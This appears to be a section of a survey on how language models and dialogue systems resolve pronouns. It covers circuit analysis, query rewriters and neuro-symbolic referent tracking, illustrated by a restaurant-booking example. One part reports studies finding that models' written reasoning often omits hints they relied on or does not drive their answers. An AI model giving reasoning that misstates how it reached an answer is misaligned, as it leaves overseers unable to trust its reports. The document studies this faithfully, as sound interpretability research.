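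In an initial search for the best layer, the scores for binding, recency and stereotype were 0.78, 0.78 and 0.74 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 1.00, 1.00 and 0.90 in Gemma 2 9B. All three sources can therefore influence the pronoun. But DAS is trained to change the output as predicted, so, like a powerful probe, it might succeed by finding something that is not specific to the hypothesis. Trinley and colleagues checked this by applying each trained rotation to the data for the other sources. The recency rotation behaved differently from the other two, which largely overlapped, so the evidence for two separate parts is stronger than for three.

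### Does binding matter?

Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Trinley and colleagues fitted a mixture of their three sources to the model's probabilities. The Jensen-Shannon similarity was between 0.915 and 0.995 for the ten models. They describe this as explaining about 91% to 99.5% of model behavior, but the similarity again measures how alike the probabilities are, not what share of the replies the mixture predicts. High scores are also easy to reach here, since binding alone, without recency or stereotype, already gave between 0.70 and 0.98.

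Removing binding from the mixture barely changed the fit. The largest drop was 0.024, and for OLMo 2 13B the fit improved by 0.022. Trinley and colleagues conclude that recency and stereotype account for most of the signal.

The models may use binding more than the mixture suggests. In the mixture, binding has one adjustable weight, while recency and stereotype each have one for every pronoun, so they can fit more of the variation. The probabilities also come from runs in which the researchers had replaced one of the model's vectors with a vector from another text, so they may not reflect what the model normally does. Most importantly, recency always gives the wrong answer when there is a distracting sentence, and a stereotype is right for only one of the three pronouns. With a distracting sentence, Qwen2.5 72B was right 82% of the time overall and 83.5% of the time when the answer was "they".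 It could hardly do that without using what the text says about the person.

Experiments on attention heads also indicate that some models use the link between a person and a pronoun. The researchers patched each head's output to find the heads that raise the probability of the right pronoun wherever the distracting sentence appears. They then switched off the highest-ranking heads and tested the models on 50 new texts. In OLMo 2 1B, switching off 11 heads lowered accuracy from 0.94 to 0.16, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only 0.07. In Qwen2.5 7B, switching off 29 heads lowered accuracy from 0.88 to 0.30. Llama 3.1 8B was hardly affected. Trinley and colleagues think these heads copy an occupation and its pronoun as one unit, whether the link comes from the text or from a stereotype. The 50 texts were unusually easy for OLMo 2 1B, which was right only 42.8% of the time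 on the general test with one distracting sentence.

In a second search, Trinley and colleagues looked for heads that copy the most recent pronoun. In most models this ability was spread over many heads, but in Qwen2.5 7B, switching off a single head raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. They take this as evidence that two ways of copying compete, so that removing one lets the other determine the pronoun. If so, switching off one head could be enough to repair a model. However, in the example text they give for this test, the most recent pronoun is also the right one, so a head that copied it should have helped. If the other texts are similar, the head must be doing something other than copying the most recent pronoun.

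### How a model arrives at "them"

In their experiment with John, Mary and her sister, Dang and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that determine whether it produces "her" or "them". If "bike" replaces "sister", "them" becomes unlikely, since people don't usually wave at bikes. The researchers wrote 300 openings of each kind, all the same length, so every word had a counterpart in the other version. They kept only the "sister" openings for which the model rated "them" as more likely than "her". They then patched one head at a time from the "bike" version into the "sister" version.

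Qwen3-1.7B has 448 attention heads, and the researchers identified three groups that matter:

- **Pronoun interpretation.** A head in layer 13 links the pronouns in the text to their antecedents, "he" to "John" and "her" to "Mary".
- **Plurality formation.** The main head of this kind is in layer 17. At the last word, it attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister", but in the other version it covers only "Mary and her" and leaves out "bike".
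- **Pronoun selection.** Two heads in layer 23 attend to the antecedents. Path patching showed that this layer's attention was the only one with a direct effect on the pronoun.

Further patching showed how the last two groups are connected. In the pronoun-selection heads, replacing the key and value at "sister" made "them" much less likely, while replacing the query at the last word had no effect. The choice of pronoun therefore depends on what earlier layers have written into the vector at "sister".

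The head in layer 13 is the closest thing in these models to a coreference resolver's record, because a person can read the antecedents off its attention map. When the researchers added "them" to the text, the head attended to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister". But this head may not play a direct role in choosing the next pronoun, so its attention map may not show how the model makes that choice.

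The researchers found matching heads in Qwen3-0.6B and in the older GPT-2 medium. They don't know whether these heads are used only for coreference. They also did not examine in detail the small networks that follow attention in each layer, though one in a late layer also had a strong effect on "them".

### Two circuits, one behavior

Researchers call such a set of parts and connections a circuit. They usually test it by switching off or overwriting the rest of the network and checking whether the behavior survives. Passing this test does not show that a circuit is the mechanism behind the behavior, because a network can contain several circuits that pass. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) showed this in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* by searching GPT-2 repeatedly and penalizing each search for reusing connections from earlier ones.

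Their main task uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They found two circuits, one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, that were each right every time on their own. The two shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their combined total. Results were similar for anaphora, where a word such as "herself" or "themselves" must match its antecedent in gender or number. The circuits in each pair were right 91% to 98% of the time and overlapped by only 5% to 6%.

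Redundancy can also mislead researchers who switch off one part at a time. Chen and colleagues identified three connections in GPT-2 that together seemed central to the task. Removing any one of them from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) acknowledges that its circuit may leave out backup components.

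If an auditor finds a circuit that uses the word "it" to book Lena, another circuit may book her without using that word. Chen and colleagues hold that each circuit is causally relevant but is one of many possible accounts. This objection applies less to interchange interventions, where the whole network keeps running and the researcher changes only what one position contains. Trinley and colleagues prefer DAS partly because many circuits are possible. The binding mechanisms also appeared in all nine models that Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested, which would be surprising if they were accidents of one search.

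The opposite problem is that one circuit can combine several mechanisms. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, and a standard search returned a single circuit that worked for both. This can happen even within a single task. In Qwen2.5 7B, a circuit derived from questions about the first object in a list reproduced 93% of the model's preference for the right answer on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth. Across 136 pairs of variants of the same task, each variant's circuit worked for the other in only 43 pairs. A circuit found with two restaurants may therefore not explain how the model handles eight.

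### Explaining a mistake

People usually ask why a system booked Lena because they think it should have booked Rosso. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested how well circuits explain errors. They used the task with Mary and John, which GPT-2 small rarely gets wrong, and checked whether circuits chose the same name as the full model. The circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the model's right answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its wrong ones. When the model made a mistake, the circuit usually gave the right answer, so it had left out whatever caused the mistake.

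Most tests of circuits would not reveal this, because errors are too rare to affect the average much. In one set of 26,000 sentences, the model made 225 errors. The best-known circuit for this task, which earlier researchers worked out by hand, reproduced 14.2% of them. Zhang and colleagues raised this to 75.1% by adding heads at particular positions, choosing the ones that helped most with errors. The circuit's agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a point. Researchers could therefore have found the causes of many errors with the same methods, but they had been using them to explain correct answers.

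The same concern applies to Dang and colleagues' three groups of heads, because the researchers discarded the openings for which the model did not prefer "them". Their account describes how the model chooses the plural, but it may not explain why the model wrote "her" when it should have written "them".

### From averages to a single reply

Averages over many texts are of limited use for explaining one booking. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that derives a circuit from a single run on a single text. The method starts from the components that directly raise the probability of the answer. For each attention head among them, it identifies which contributions from earlier layers made the head attend where it did, by calculating which ones would have to be missing for its attention weight to fall below a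 threshold. It then repeats this for the heads that made those contributions.

With this method, the researchers found that GPT-2 solves the task with Mary and John in two ways, depending on the order of the names. If the correct name comes second, several heads mark it with a feature that another language model described as "second item in a parallel pair". If it comes first, the network relies on more general clues about repetition. Pythia-160M, another small model, was more sensitive to the wording. Averaging over all the sentences would have obscured these differences. "Rosso at eight and Lena at seven" is also a parallel pair, and a similar feature could favor Lena whatever the user meant.

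The descriptions are the weakest part. Contributions were judged interpretable if a language model could tell typical examples of a feature from random ones. By this test, 63% were interpretable in GPT-2, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in the larger Gemma 2 2B. The method also doesn't trace what caused the small networks between the attention steps to make their contributions. The researchers compared circuits only for sentences the model had completed correctly, so their results don't show how well the method explains mistakes.

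### Patching the restaurant dialogue

An interchange intervention on the booking system would need a third restaurant. With only Rosso and Lena, there are two possible bookings but three outcomes to tell apart. The copied vector may carry a place in the list, carry a particular name or have no effect. Suppose the system offers Rosso, Lena and Milo, in that order, and books Milo when the user types "Book it for four". In a second conversation, the order is Lena, Rosso, Milo, and the system books Lena because the user has made clear that only Lena will do. The researcher copies the vector just before the restaurant's name in the reply from the second conversation into the first:

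| Booking after the copy | What the copied vector carried |
|---|---|
| Rosso | A place in the list (first) |
| Lena | A particular restaurant |
| Milo | Nothing that affects the choice at this point |

Either of the first two results would show that a researcher can change the booking by changing the choice inside the network. But the vector just before the name comes at the end of the process, so it would look the same whether the system had interpreted "it" or just tended to book the last restaurant. To find out whether the pronoun matters, the researcher would have to copy the vector at "it" instead and control for the bypasses.

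A smaller edit would reduce the risk of transferring something else along with the choice. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes such an edit for texts with two pairs of items. The edit subtracts the average vector for questions about the first pair and adds the average for questions about the second, leaving the rest of the vector unchanged. The averages come from one half of the items and the tests use the other half, so the edit can't succeed by carrying over a particular name. To apply this to the booking system, the researcher would need many conversations in which the user clearly means the first restaurant and many in which they clearly mean the second.

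All of this requires access to the network's internal vectors. Developers have that access for their own models, and anyone can have it for open models, but a restaurant that rents a closed model can only change the conversation and observe the reply.

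## Stating the referent in words: rewritten requests and written reasoning

A dialogue system can show what it takes a pronoun to refer to by rewriting the user's request. Before any other component acts on "Book it for four", a model rewrites the request as "Book Lena for four". Anyone can read the new sentence without access to the model's vectors, and an engineer can change the name before passing the sentence on. The rest of the system needs no new format because the rewrite is an ordinary request.

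### Most requests lean on earlier ones

Su, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Multi-turn Dialogue Modelling with Utterance ReWriter*, built such a rewriter for Chinese chatbots at Tencent. They first examined 2,000 conversations and found that 33.5% of utterances had coreference, 52.4% had omissions and 29.7% had neither. (About 16% had both, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) In one example, a chatbot names *Titanic* as its favorite film and the user asks "Why?" A coreference resolver finds no pronoun to link, but a rewriter can fill in the missing words and produce "Why do you like Titanic most?"

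Su and colleagues' model rewrites the latest utterance using only words copied from it or from the conversation history. It learned from 40,000 examples by human annotators, half of which needed no change. On new examples that needed rewriting, its sentence matched the human version exactly 55.84% of the time, and it left 98.14% of the others unchanged. When it resolved a reference, it chose the right mention 93% of the time, compared with 82% for a coreference resolver trained on the same data.

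The rest of the system then works from the rewritten sentence alone. Su and colleagues tried this in a chatbot that sorts requests into 30 kinds, such as weather or shopping. A user asked about the weather in Beijing, then asked what clothes would be suitable. The original chatbot classified the second question as shopping and asked what the user wanted to buy. When the question was rewritten as "What clothes are suitable for weather in Beijing", the chatbot recommended a coat. Across the test, sorting precision rose from 80.77% to 89.91% with rewriting.

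Their second chatbot, for small talk, is harder to explain. It sends every message to two engines, one for single messages and one for whole conversations, and picks the best reply. Su and colleagues put the rewriter in front of the first engine only. In a month-long trial, the average conversation grew from 6.3 to 7.7 turns, so the rewriter apparently helped. But any given reply may have come from the other engine, in which case the rewrite doesn't show how the reply was produced.

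### Plain language between assistants

Voice assistants have a further reason to rewrite requests, because they pass requests on to many programs by different developers. *Scaling Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking via Query Reformulation* (Rastogi, Chen and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which the user asks one program who wrote *Sapiens* and then says "Buy his latest book", which goes to a shopping program. The first program labels Yuval Harari an "author", while the second expects a "creator". A component that translates between such formats has to learn every pairing, and the number of pairings grows with the square of the number of programs. The rewriter instead sends the shopping program "Buy Yuval Harari's latest book", which it can handle like the first request in a conversation.

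Rastogi and colleagues compared their rewriter with an earlier method that translates stored entries from one format to another. They measured how well each recovered the entities a request needed, using F1, a score that combines precision (how many of the entities it gave were right) with recall (how many of the right ones it gave):

| Where the entity last came up | Translating entries | Rewriting |
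|---|---|---|
| In the request itself | 95.1 | 96.2 |
| In the system's last reply | 76.6 | 93.7 |
| In the user's previous turn | 76.9 | 95.8 |
| Further back | 17.0 | 77.1 |

A reader can often spot a mistake in a rewrite at once. After a user found a Starbucks in Redmond and asked "How do I get there?", a simpler version of the rewriter produced "how can i get to redmond", which replaced "there" with the city. The full version named the Starbucks and its street.

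These scores compare rewrites with reference versions. Rastogi and colleagues would have preferred to check whether the receiving program took the right action, but that would have meant instrumenting thousands of programs. They did test replies on one set of dialogues, from an in-car assistant. The reply generator's F1 for naming the right entities was 33.6 on the original requests, 36.1 on the model's rewrites and 38.0 on rewrites by people. Even ideal rewriting removed only a small part of the errors, so the rest must have other causes.

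### How GECOR copies the missing words

Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2019), in *GECOR*, applied the idea to restaurant dialogues much like the one about Rosso and Lena. GECOR is a small recurrent encoder-decoder with two encoders, one for the latest utterance and one for the whole dialogue. As it writes the completed request, the decoder uses attention over the latest utterance and can copy words from the dialogue. The probability of the next word $y_t$ is

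$$P(y_t)=P^g(y_t)+P^c(y_t),\qquad P^c(y_t)=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i:\,c_i=y_t}e^{\psi_c(c_i)}.$$

Here $P^g$ is the probability of generating the word from a fixed vocabulary of 800 words, and $P^c$ is the probability of copying it. $c_i$ is the word at position $i$ of the dialogue, $\psi_c(c_i)$ is the score the network gives it, and $Z$ is the scaling factor that makes the probabilities add up to one.

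The copy formula sums over every position where the same word occurs, which would matter for "Book it for four". Suppose the exponentials of the scores are 2.5 and 3.0 for the two mentions of Rosso, 4.0 for Lena and 0.5 for everything else together, and that neither name is in the vocabulary. Then $Z$ is 10, "Rosso" gets a probability of 0.55 and "Lena" gets 0.40, so GECOR writes "Book Rosso for four". The mention-ranking resolver chose Lena from the same numbers because it split Rosso's share between two mentions. But GECOR groups mentions by spelling, so if the system had called Rosso "the wine bar" the second time, Rosso's share would be split again.

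The data come from CamRest676, a public collection of 676 restaurant dialogues with 2,744 user utterances. Quan and colleagues' annotators supplied incomplete versions of 1,331 of these utterances. For example, one user's "I don't care about the price range" has the variants "I don't care" and "I don't care about it". The annotators wrote many of these versions themselves, so the count doesn't show how often real users leave things out.

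GECOR reproduced the reference text exactly for 68.52% of a mixture of complete and incomplete requests, against 50.38% for an earlier network that could not copy. It left 92.03% of complete requests intact but matched the reference text for only 42.04% of incomplete ones. The second figure understates its performance, because when Quan and colleagues examined the mismatches, only 6.3% still contained an unresolved reference or omission. Most of the rest were paraphrases, such as "Any food type will be fine" for "Any type of restaurant will be fine".

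Other mismatches would matter to a user. Where "them" meant the price range and the location, GECOR sometimes restored only the price range. It also turned "How about Chinese food?" into "How about international food on the south side of town?" Quan and colleagues count this as a minor error because the added location is right, but the user would get the wrong restaurants. A rewriter can change the meaning of words that needed no interpretation, and an engineer who checks only what it filled in for the pronoun would miss this.

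### Paths around the rewrite

Quan and colleagues then built GECOR into a complete dialogue system with three decoders. The first writes search terms, such as "Italian, cheap", the second writes the completed request, and the third writes the reply. The system looks up restaurants with the search terms, which it finishes before it starts the completed request, so getting a name wrong or correcting it in that request can't change the search.

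People can read the rewritten request, but the reply doesn't have to depend on it, because the reply decoder also has direct access to the user's original words. The second decoder passes it the vectors behind the completed request, not the printed sentence, so editing that sentence wouldn't change the reply.

Success F1, which measures how well the system's replies supply the information users ask for, still rose from 82.17 to 86.00 on requests with pronouns and other anaphora. That nearly equals the 86.30 the original system reached on complete requests. On requests with omissions, the gain was only 0.8 points. These gains don't show that the replies depend on the rewrite, because training adjusts the encoders for all three tasks together, and learning to complete requests may have improved the vectors that the reply decoder uses directly.

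Current systems often deliberately keep the user's original message alongside the rewrite. *Sifei at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Meng and Ilvovsky, 2026) describes an entry to a contest in answering questions over several turns using document search. GPT-5.2 rewrites the user's last message so that it stands alone, and the system joins the message and the rewrite into one query, which it uses both to search and to generate the answer. The entry came third of 38 in the search part, where the top systems all rewrote the user's question.

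On the development data, Meng and Ilvovsky scored searches by how high the relevant passages ranked among the first five results, with 1 as a perfect score. Their rewrites raised the score from 0.3507, for the last message alone, to 0.4144. Joining the rewrite and the last message gave 0.4150, which is barely higher. Using both helped the answers more, raising their score from 0.5813 with the rewrite alone to 0.5922. Meng and Ilvovsky suggest that a rewrite alone can bias the system "toward the rewriter's interpretation", while the original words keep it close to the question.

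That is a good reason to include the original message, but doing so makes the answer harder to explain. If the rewriter misreads the user and the answer comes out right anyway, the rewrite no longer describes what the system did. How much this matters depends on the message. "Book it for four" adds almost nothing to "Book Lena for four", because "it" can't be resolved without the earlier turns. "Book the later one for four" adds more, since Rosso's table is at eight and Lena's is at seven. If the rewriter turned that message into "Book Lena for four", the next component would receive two conflicting instructions, and only an experiment could show which it follows.

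### A mediator between the user and the model

Liu and colleagues attributed much of the trouble with long conversations to users' ambiguous wording. In their system, a language model called the "mediator" reads the whole conversation and writes one complete request in the user's voice. The model that does the task, which they call the assistant, receives only this request, not the conversation itself. To guide the mediator, another model compares a few failed conversations with complete requests for the same tasks and writes general rules for rewriting.

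| Model | Complete request | Request in fragments | Fragments with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered between 55% and 62% of the loss. Other ways of condensing the conversation recovered much less. With GPT-4o-mini, a summary raised the score from 53.6 to 54.7, and a memory system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5.

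Liu and colleagues' own results make it hard to believe their claim that the fragments lack information that reasoning cannot supply. The mediator works from the same fragments, and its rules contain no facts about the particular task, so most of what the assistant needed must have been in the conversation. The gain also reflects more than pronoun resolution, because the mediator shields the assistant from its own earlier wrong answers.

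One of the rules can cause a rewriter to make systematic errors. It requires the mediator to collect details "provided exclusively by the user" and to ignore what the assistant said. This makes sense when the assistant has been guessing at an arithmetic problem. But in the restaurant dialogue, only the system mentioned Lena, so a mediator that followed the rule strictly could write only "Book Rosso for four". An engineer could still find the cause, because the rules are also in plain language.

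Arbuzov, Dave and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Then Focus*, rewrite whole customer-service calls as short statements before other models analyze them. For example, "No, I'm good for now" becomes a refusal of Boost Mobile, the phone service the agent had offered a turn earlier. The rewriter may replace a pronoun only with an antecedent from the stretch of conversation it has been given. Each statement keeps the number of the turn it came from, which in this case identifies the refusal but not the turn that named Boost Mobile. A record of how a pronoun was resolved would ideally include both turns.

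The rewrites didn't help every model. In a test on 66 calls, models had to judge whether the company should stop offering a customer a product. GLM-4.7-flash's F1 rose from 0.45 on the raw transcripts to 0.58 on the rewritten calls, while Qwen3-32B's fell from 0.70 to 0.63. These differences are uncertain with so few calls, but they suggest that a record that is clearer to people is not always easier for a model to use.

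Developers can also train a rewriter for its effect on the reply. Cao, Li and Zhu (2026) do this for chats among several people in *Discourse Coherence and Response-Guided Context Rewriting for Multi-Party Dialogue Generation*. Their rewriter generates several versions of a conversation and is trained to favor those that make clear who is addressing whom and lead to replies close to the recorded ones. Such training should strengthen the link between record and reply, but it could also reward a rewrite that prompts a good reply while misstating what someone meant. Cao and colleagues discard versions whose meaning drifts too far from the original. Their finished system rewrites a conversation only when its coherence score is low, so many replies have no rewrite.

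### Naming the referent before replying

A language model can also produce the record itself, without a separate component, by writing out its reasoning before the reply. For example, it might write "The user probably means Lena, which has a table at seven" and then confirm the booking. But the model can always bypass that sentence, because it can attend just as directly to the conversation when it generates the reply.

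Written reasoning can make a model better at choosing referents. *Reasoning over Object Descriptions Improves Coreference Resolution in Task-Based Dialogue Systems* (2026) tests how well models use written descriptions to identify the items a customer refers to in shopping conversations about clothes and furniture. Adding reasoning to the examples in the prompt raised F1 by about 10 points on average. For Qwen2.5 7B, precision rose from 28.8 to 49.9 while recall fell from 70.1 to 57.3, so the model named fewer wrong items but also missed more of the right ones. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained specifically for reasoning, did not do particularly well.

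Gautam (2026), in *Training in Step-by-Step Formal Reasoning Improves Pronominal Reasoning in Language Models*, asked whether training in mathematics, programming and logic also helps language models with pronouns. Earlier work on pronoun fidelity gave reason to doubt this, because asking ordinary models to reason step by step had made them worse at the task. Gautam compared six models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which answered directly, with retrained versions that reasoned first. DeepSeek had trained these versions on written reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, using 600,000 examples of formal reasoning and 200,000 of other kinds, such as translation.

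In three of the six test sets, models must identify whom a pronoun refers to, and in the other three they must choose the right pronoun for a person. Accuracy rose on all six, by 31% on average relative to the original models. Most models still ended up only just above chance on the tests where Gautam could calculate chance accuracy. They also did worse when a text mentioned a second person, even in passing.

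Some of the gain had little to do with pronouns. Five of the six original models had not been trained to follow instructions, and many of their wrong answers were incomplete or did not address the question. One of these, Llama 8B, improved by 68%. Llama 70B, the only model that already followed instructions, gained less on the questions about whom a pronoun refers to and got worse on two of the three tests of choosing a pronoun. Gautam notes that nobody can fully separate the two effects without DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not released.

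Gautam also read the reasoning. Of 116 answers that were wrong before the extra training and right after it, 78% came with plausible reasoning. One answer worked out the object form of "ae/aer", pronouns the model hadn't learned, by comparing them with "he" and "him". Others relied on sentence structure or on gender stereotypes, which can produce a right answer for a bad reason. The remaining 22% were right despite implausible reasoning. Gautam warns that people's impressions of such text can differ substantially from what a model relies on.

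### Does the answer follow the reasoning?

To test this, researchers change the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) describes inserting an error into the written steps and letting the model continue. Older experiments deleted steps or made the model answer early. Deleting the reasoning shows whether the model needs it, while inserting an error shows whether the reasoning constrains what comes next. A model can be constrained by reasoning it doesn't need. For example, it might book Lena with or without its reasoning, but book Rosso if someone changes the name in the reasoning.

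Another test checks, without changing the reasoning, whether it mentions a known influence. Researchers put a hint in the question and look for cases where it changed the answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Chen and others found in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on such hints less than 20% of the time. The booking system could fail in the same way if the order in which the options were offered determined its choice but its reasoning mentioned only the size of the party.

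An inserted error can also change an answer simply by confusing the model. To address this, *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) designs each change to point to one particular new answer and counts it as successful only if the model gives that answer. The study also applies a more common test, based on the visible text, to the same questions to measure how much the two tests disagree.

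*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows how a model can learn to ignore its own steps. The researchers trained small transformers on arithmetic with one intermediate step, such as (5 × 4) − 3 → 20 − 3 → 17. After the 20 is changed to 30, a model that uses the step should answer 27, while one that works directly from the problem should still answer 17. The researchers added errors to both the problems and the steps in the training data. The models kept some stepwise reasoning as long as errors in the steps stayed below a critical level. Above that level, changing the step hardly affected the answer. This is expected if training favors the more reliable source, since a model gains little from using steps that are often wrong.

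These are toy models, so we can't infer from the critical level how commercial models behave. But the mechanism could apply to a booking system. If its training conversations contained careless reasoning followed by correct bookings, it might learn to make bookings without relying on the reasoning it writes.

### One pronoun, four answers

What a model states about a pronoun also depends on how someone asks. Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Ambiguous Plural Reference?*, used sentences like "The engineer attached the engine to the boxcar and sent it", where "it" could be the engine, the boxcar or the train that they now form. They put four questions to two models, Aya-Expanse-8B and Qwen2.5-7B:

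| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| What could "it" refer to? List all possibilities. | Aya named a single part; Qwen named both parts half the time; both rarely named the whole |
| Which of these does "it" refer to? | Usually the first part; almost never "any of the above" |
| Can "it" refer to the train? | Yes in 61% (Aya) and 59% (Qwen) of cases |
| Is "it" ambiguous? | Yes in 100% of cases |

The models thus labeled every one of these pronouns ambiguous but almost never chose the option that expressed this ambiguity. They also accepted the whole as a referent more often when the question mentioned it. Aya accepted the whole almost as often when the sentence described taking the object apart. For example, when the sentence described a worker removing the suspension from a chassis, Aya accepted the car as a possible referent of "it".

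Both models are small, and Dang and colleagues didn't ask people the same questions, though people may also struggle to notice ambiguity. *Correct-Detect* (2025) compares how consistently people and models answer questions about clear and ambiguous pronouns. When a sentence became ambiguous, people's consistency changed about four times as much as the models'.

For the booking system, a statement produced on request is therefore weak evidence. If an engineer asks afterwards "Did 'it' mean Lena?", the name in the question may influence the answer. A rewrite produced before the booking avoids that problem, but it can hide the ambiguity, because "Book Rosso for four" looks the same whether the rewriter gave Rosso a probability of 0.55 or 0.99. A designer could have the system save the probabilities, or ask the user when they are close.

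### Changing Lena to Rosso

Suppose the rewriter has written "Book Lena for four". An engineer changes "Lena" to "Rosso" and lets the system continue. For a fair test, both restaurants need a free table for four. Otherwise the system could follow the edit, find Rosso full and book Lena after all. What should happen depends on what the next component receives:

| What the next component receives | Booking after the edit |
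|---|---|
| Only the rewrite | Rosso |
| The rewrite and "Book it for four" | Probably Rosso, since "it" alone names no one |
| The rewrite and the whole conversation | Rosso or Lena, depending on which input has more influence |
| The vectors behind the rewrite, as in GECOR | Lena, because the edit never reaches the component |

In the first case, the engineer can predict the outcome from how the components are connected, provided the booking component carries out its instructions. In the third case, the engineer can find out only by running the experiment on many conversations. Suppose that in 100 conversations, the edit moves the booking to Rosso 60 times, leaves it with Lena 25 times and leads to an error message or a question 15 times. The edit changed the outcome in 75% of cases, but the booking matched the edited record in only 60%. The engineer should also run the same conversations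 without the edit, in case some bookings would have gone to Rosso anyway.

The same test works on a model's written reasoning if the engineer can edit it and have the model continue from there. If the model writes "Actually, the user must mean Lena" and books Lena, it hasn't followed the edited sentence, but the correction is visible. If it books Lena without comment, the reasoning was misleading. If it books Rosso, the text can affect the booking, but the model may still have picked Lena before it wrote anything. The engineer can check this by removing the reasoning and seeing which restaurant the model books.

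These tests concern only the gap between the record and the reply, which a designer can close by sending the booking component nothing but the rewrite. There is another gap between the conversation and the record. "Book Lena for four" shows which restaurant the rewriter chose but not why. As with the mention-ranking resolver, the reason stays inside a neural network.

Written reasoning can address this second gap by giving a reason for the choice, such as "Lena was the last restaurant mentioned", but that reason also needs to be checked. If the model chose Lena for that reason, reversing the order in which the restaurants are offered should change its choice to Rosso. If the model still chooses Lena and now explains that Lena was mentioned first, the reason it first gave did not produce the choice.

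A rewritten request can still leave a reference to resolve, even if the system follows it exactly. A name is itself a referring expression, so if two restaurants are called Lena, the booking component still has to choose between them.

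## A calendar assistant that turns "that" into a program instruction

A system can record a referent as a pointer to an entry in its own memory rather than as a name, which distinguishes between two restaurants called Lena. Bufe, Burkett and colleagues (2020) describe such an assistant in *Task-Oriented Dialogue as Dataflow Synthesis*. They built it at Semantic Machines, a Microsoft group, to handle requests about calendars, weather, places and people. A neural encoder-decoder translates each request into a small program. Conventional software then runs the program and adds its steps to a graph of the conversation so far. Researchers call systems that combine a neural network with explicit symbols neuro-symbolic.

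### From "that" to refer()

When a user asks "When is the next retreat?", the network writes this program:

```
start(findEvent(EventSpec(name='retreat', start=after(now()))))
```

The software looks for an upcoming calendar event named "retreat" and returns its start time. Each function call becomes a node in a dataflow graph, in which arrows connect every computation to its inputs and its result. Like the discourse model in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, the graph stores the entities that have come up, but it also stores the computations that produced them.

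The user then asks "What day of the week is that?" and the network writes `dayOfWeek(refer())`. It translates "that" into `refer()`, an instruction to find a suitable earlier node. Here `refer()` finds the start time of the retreat, and the assistant answers that it's a Monday. The network only had to recognize that the request refers back to something, not work out which date the user meant.

The instruction can carry a constraint on what to look for:

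- A type constraint limits the search to one kind of thing. "The meeting" becomes `refer(Constraint[Event]())`, which matches any event.
- A property constraint adds a detail, so "the Thursday meeting" matches only an event that falls on a Thursday.
- A role constraint matches a value by the part it played in an earlier program. "The month" can find "April" because an earlier call used it as its month.

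Annotators often don't need to specify the type, because the software can infer it from the rest of the program. For example, `dayOfWeek` only accepts a date, so a `refer()` call inside it must return one. The method also covers requests that leave out the pronoun. If the assistant mentions a meeting tomorrow and the user types "What time?", the right program still contains a reference to the meeting.

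Earlier systems that translated questions into programs mostly copied words or fragments from the previous program, according to the survey *Context Dependent Semantic Parsing* (Li, Qu and Haffari, 2020). One system from 2019 marked references with a placeholder, REF, but used a neural component to choose what to put in its place, whereas Bufe and colleagues used a rule.

### The rule that picks the referent

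Several nodes may satisfy a constraint, so the software ranks them by salience, or how prominent each one is at that point in the conversation. Bufe and colleagues wrote the ranking rule by hand. The software starts at the top node of the user's previous request and chooses that node if it fits. Otherwise, it chooses the fitting node it can reach in the fewest steps. Each step goes from a computation to one of its inputs or to its result, or from one utterance to the next or previous one. If nothing in the past several utterances fits, the software searches a database, where it can find, for example, a contact called Adam whom nobody has mentioned yet.

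A fixed rule always gives the same referent for the same graph and constraint, and a person can work out why, but the referent can still be wrong. *Hy-MultiTurn* (Ye, Tao et al., 2026) tests language models on long Chinese conversations in which the referent of "it" came up more than 20 turns earlier. In one, the user discusses tickets about refund evidence, later brings up a ticket about resubmitting documents, and asks "Does it still go that way?" "It" refers to the refund tickets, and the typical error is to choose the more recent ticket. A rule that prefers nearby nodes would make the same error unless the constraint excluded that ticket.

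### The program that books Lena

The assistant has no functions for booking tables, so the ones below are invented in its notation. Suppose that Rosso's table at eight seats two people and Lena's table at seven seats four. The user's opening question becomes `findTable(restaurant='Rosso', date=tonight())`, and "Book it for four" becomes:

```
bookTable(
  table=refer(Constraint[Table](seats=atLeast(4))),
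  people=4)
```

Leaving out small parts such as the date, the graph now has five nodes:

| Node | Where it comes from | Content | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user's question | findTable for Rosso tonight | Node 2 |
| 2 | Running node 1 | Table at Rosso, 8 p.m., seats 2 | Itself |
| 3 | The system's reply | Table at Lena, 7 p.m., seats 4 | Itself |
| 4 | "Book it for four" | refer, at least 4 seats | Node 3 |
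| 5 | "Book it for four" | bookTable with node 4, 4 people | Booking at Lena |

The assistant's replies also add to the graph, which is why node 3 exists and why entities that only the assistant has mentioned are available for later reference. An auditor would see the choice of Lena at node 4, whose result is node 3, and would also see the reason for it, which is that Rosso's table doesn't have four seats.

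Changing the constraint changes the choice:

| Constraint | Table selected | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| At least 4 seats | Lena | Only Lena's table is big enough |
| Any table | Rosso | Both fit, and the user's previous request was about Rosso |
| Restaurant is Rosso | Rosso | Only one table fits |

When the type is the only constraint, the rule selects Rosso even though Lena was the last restaurant mentioned, because it starts from the user's previous request rather than the assistant's reply.

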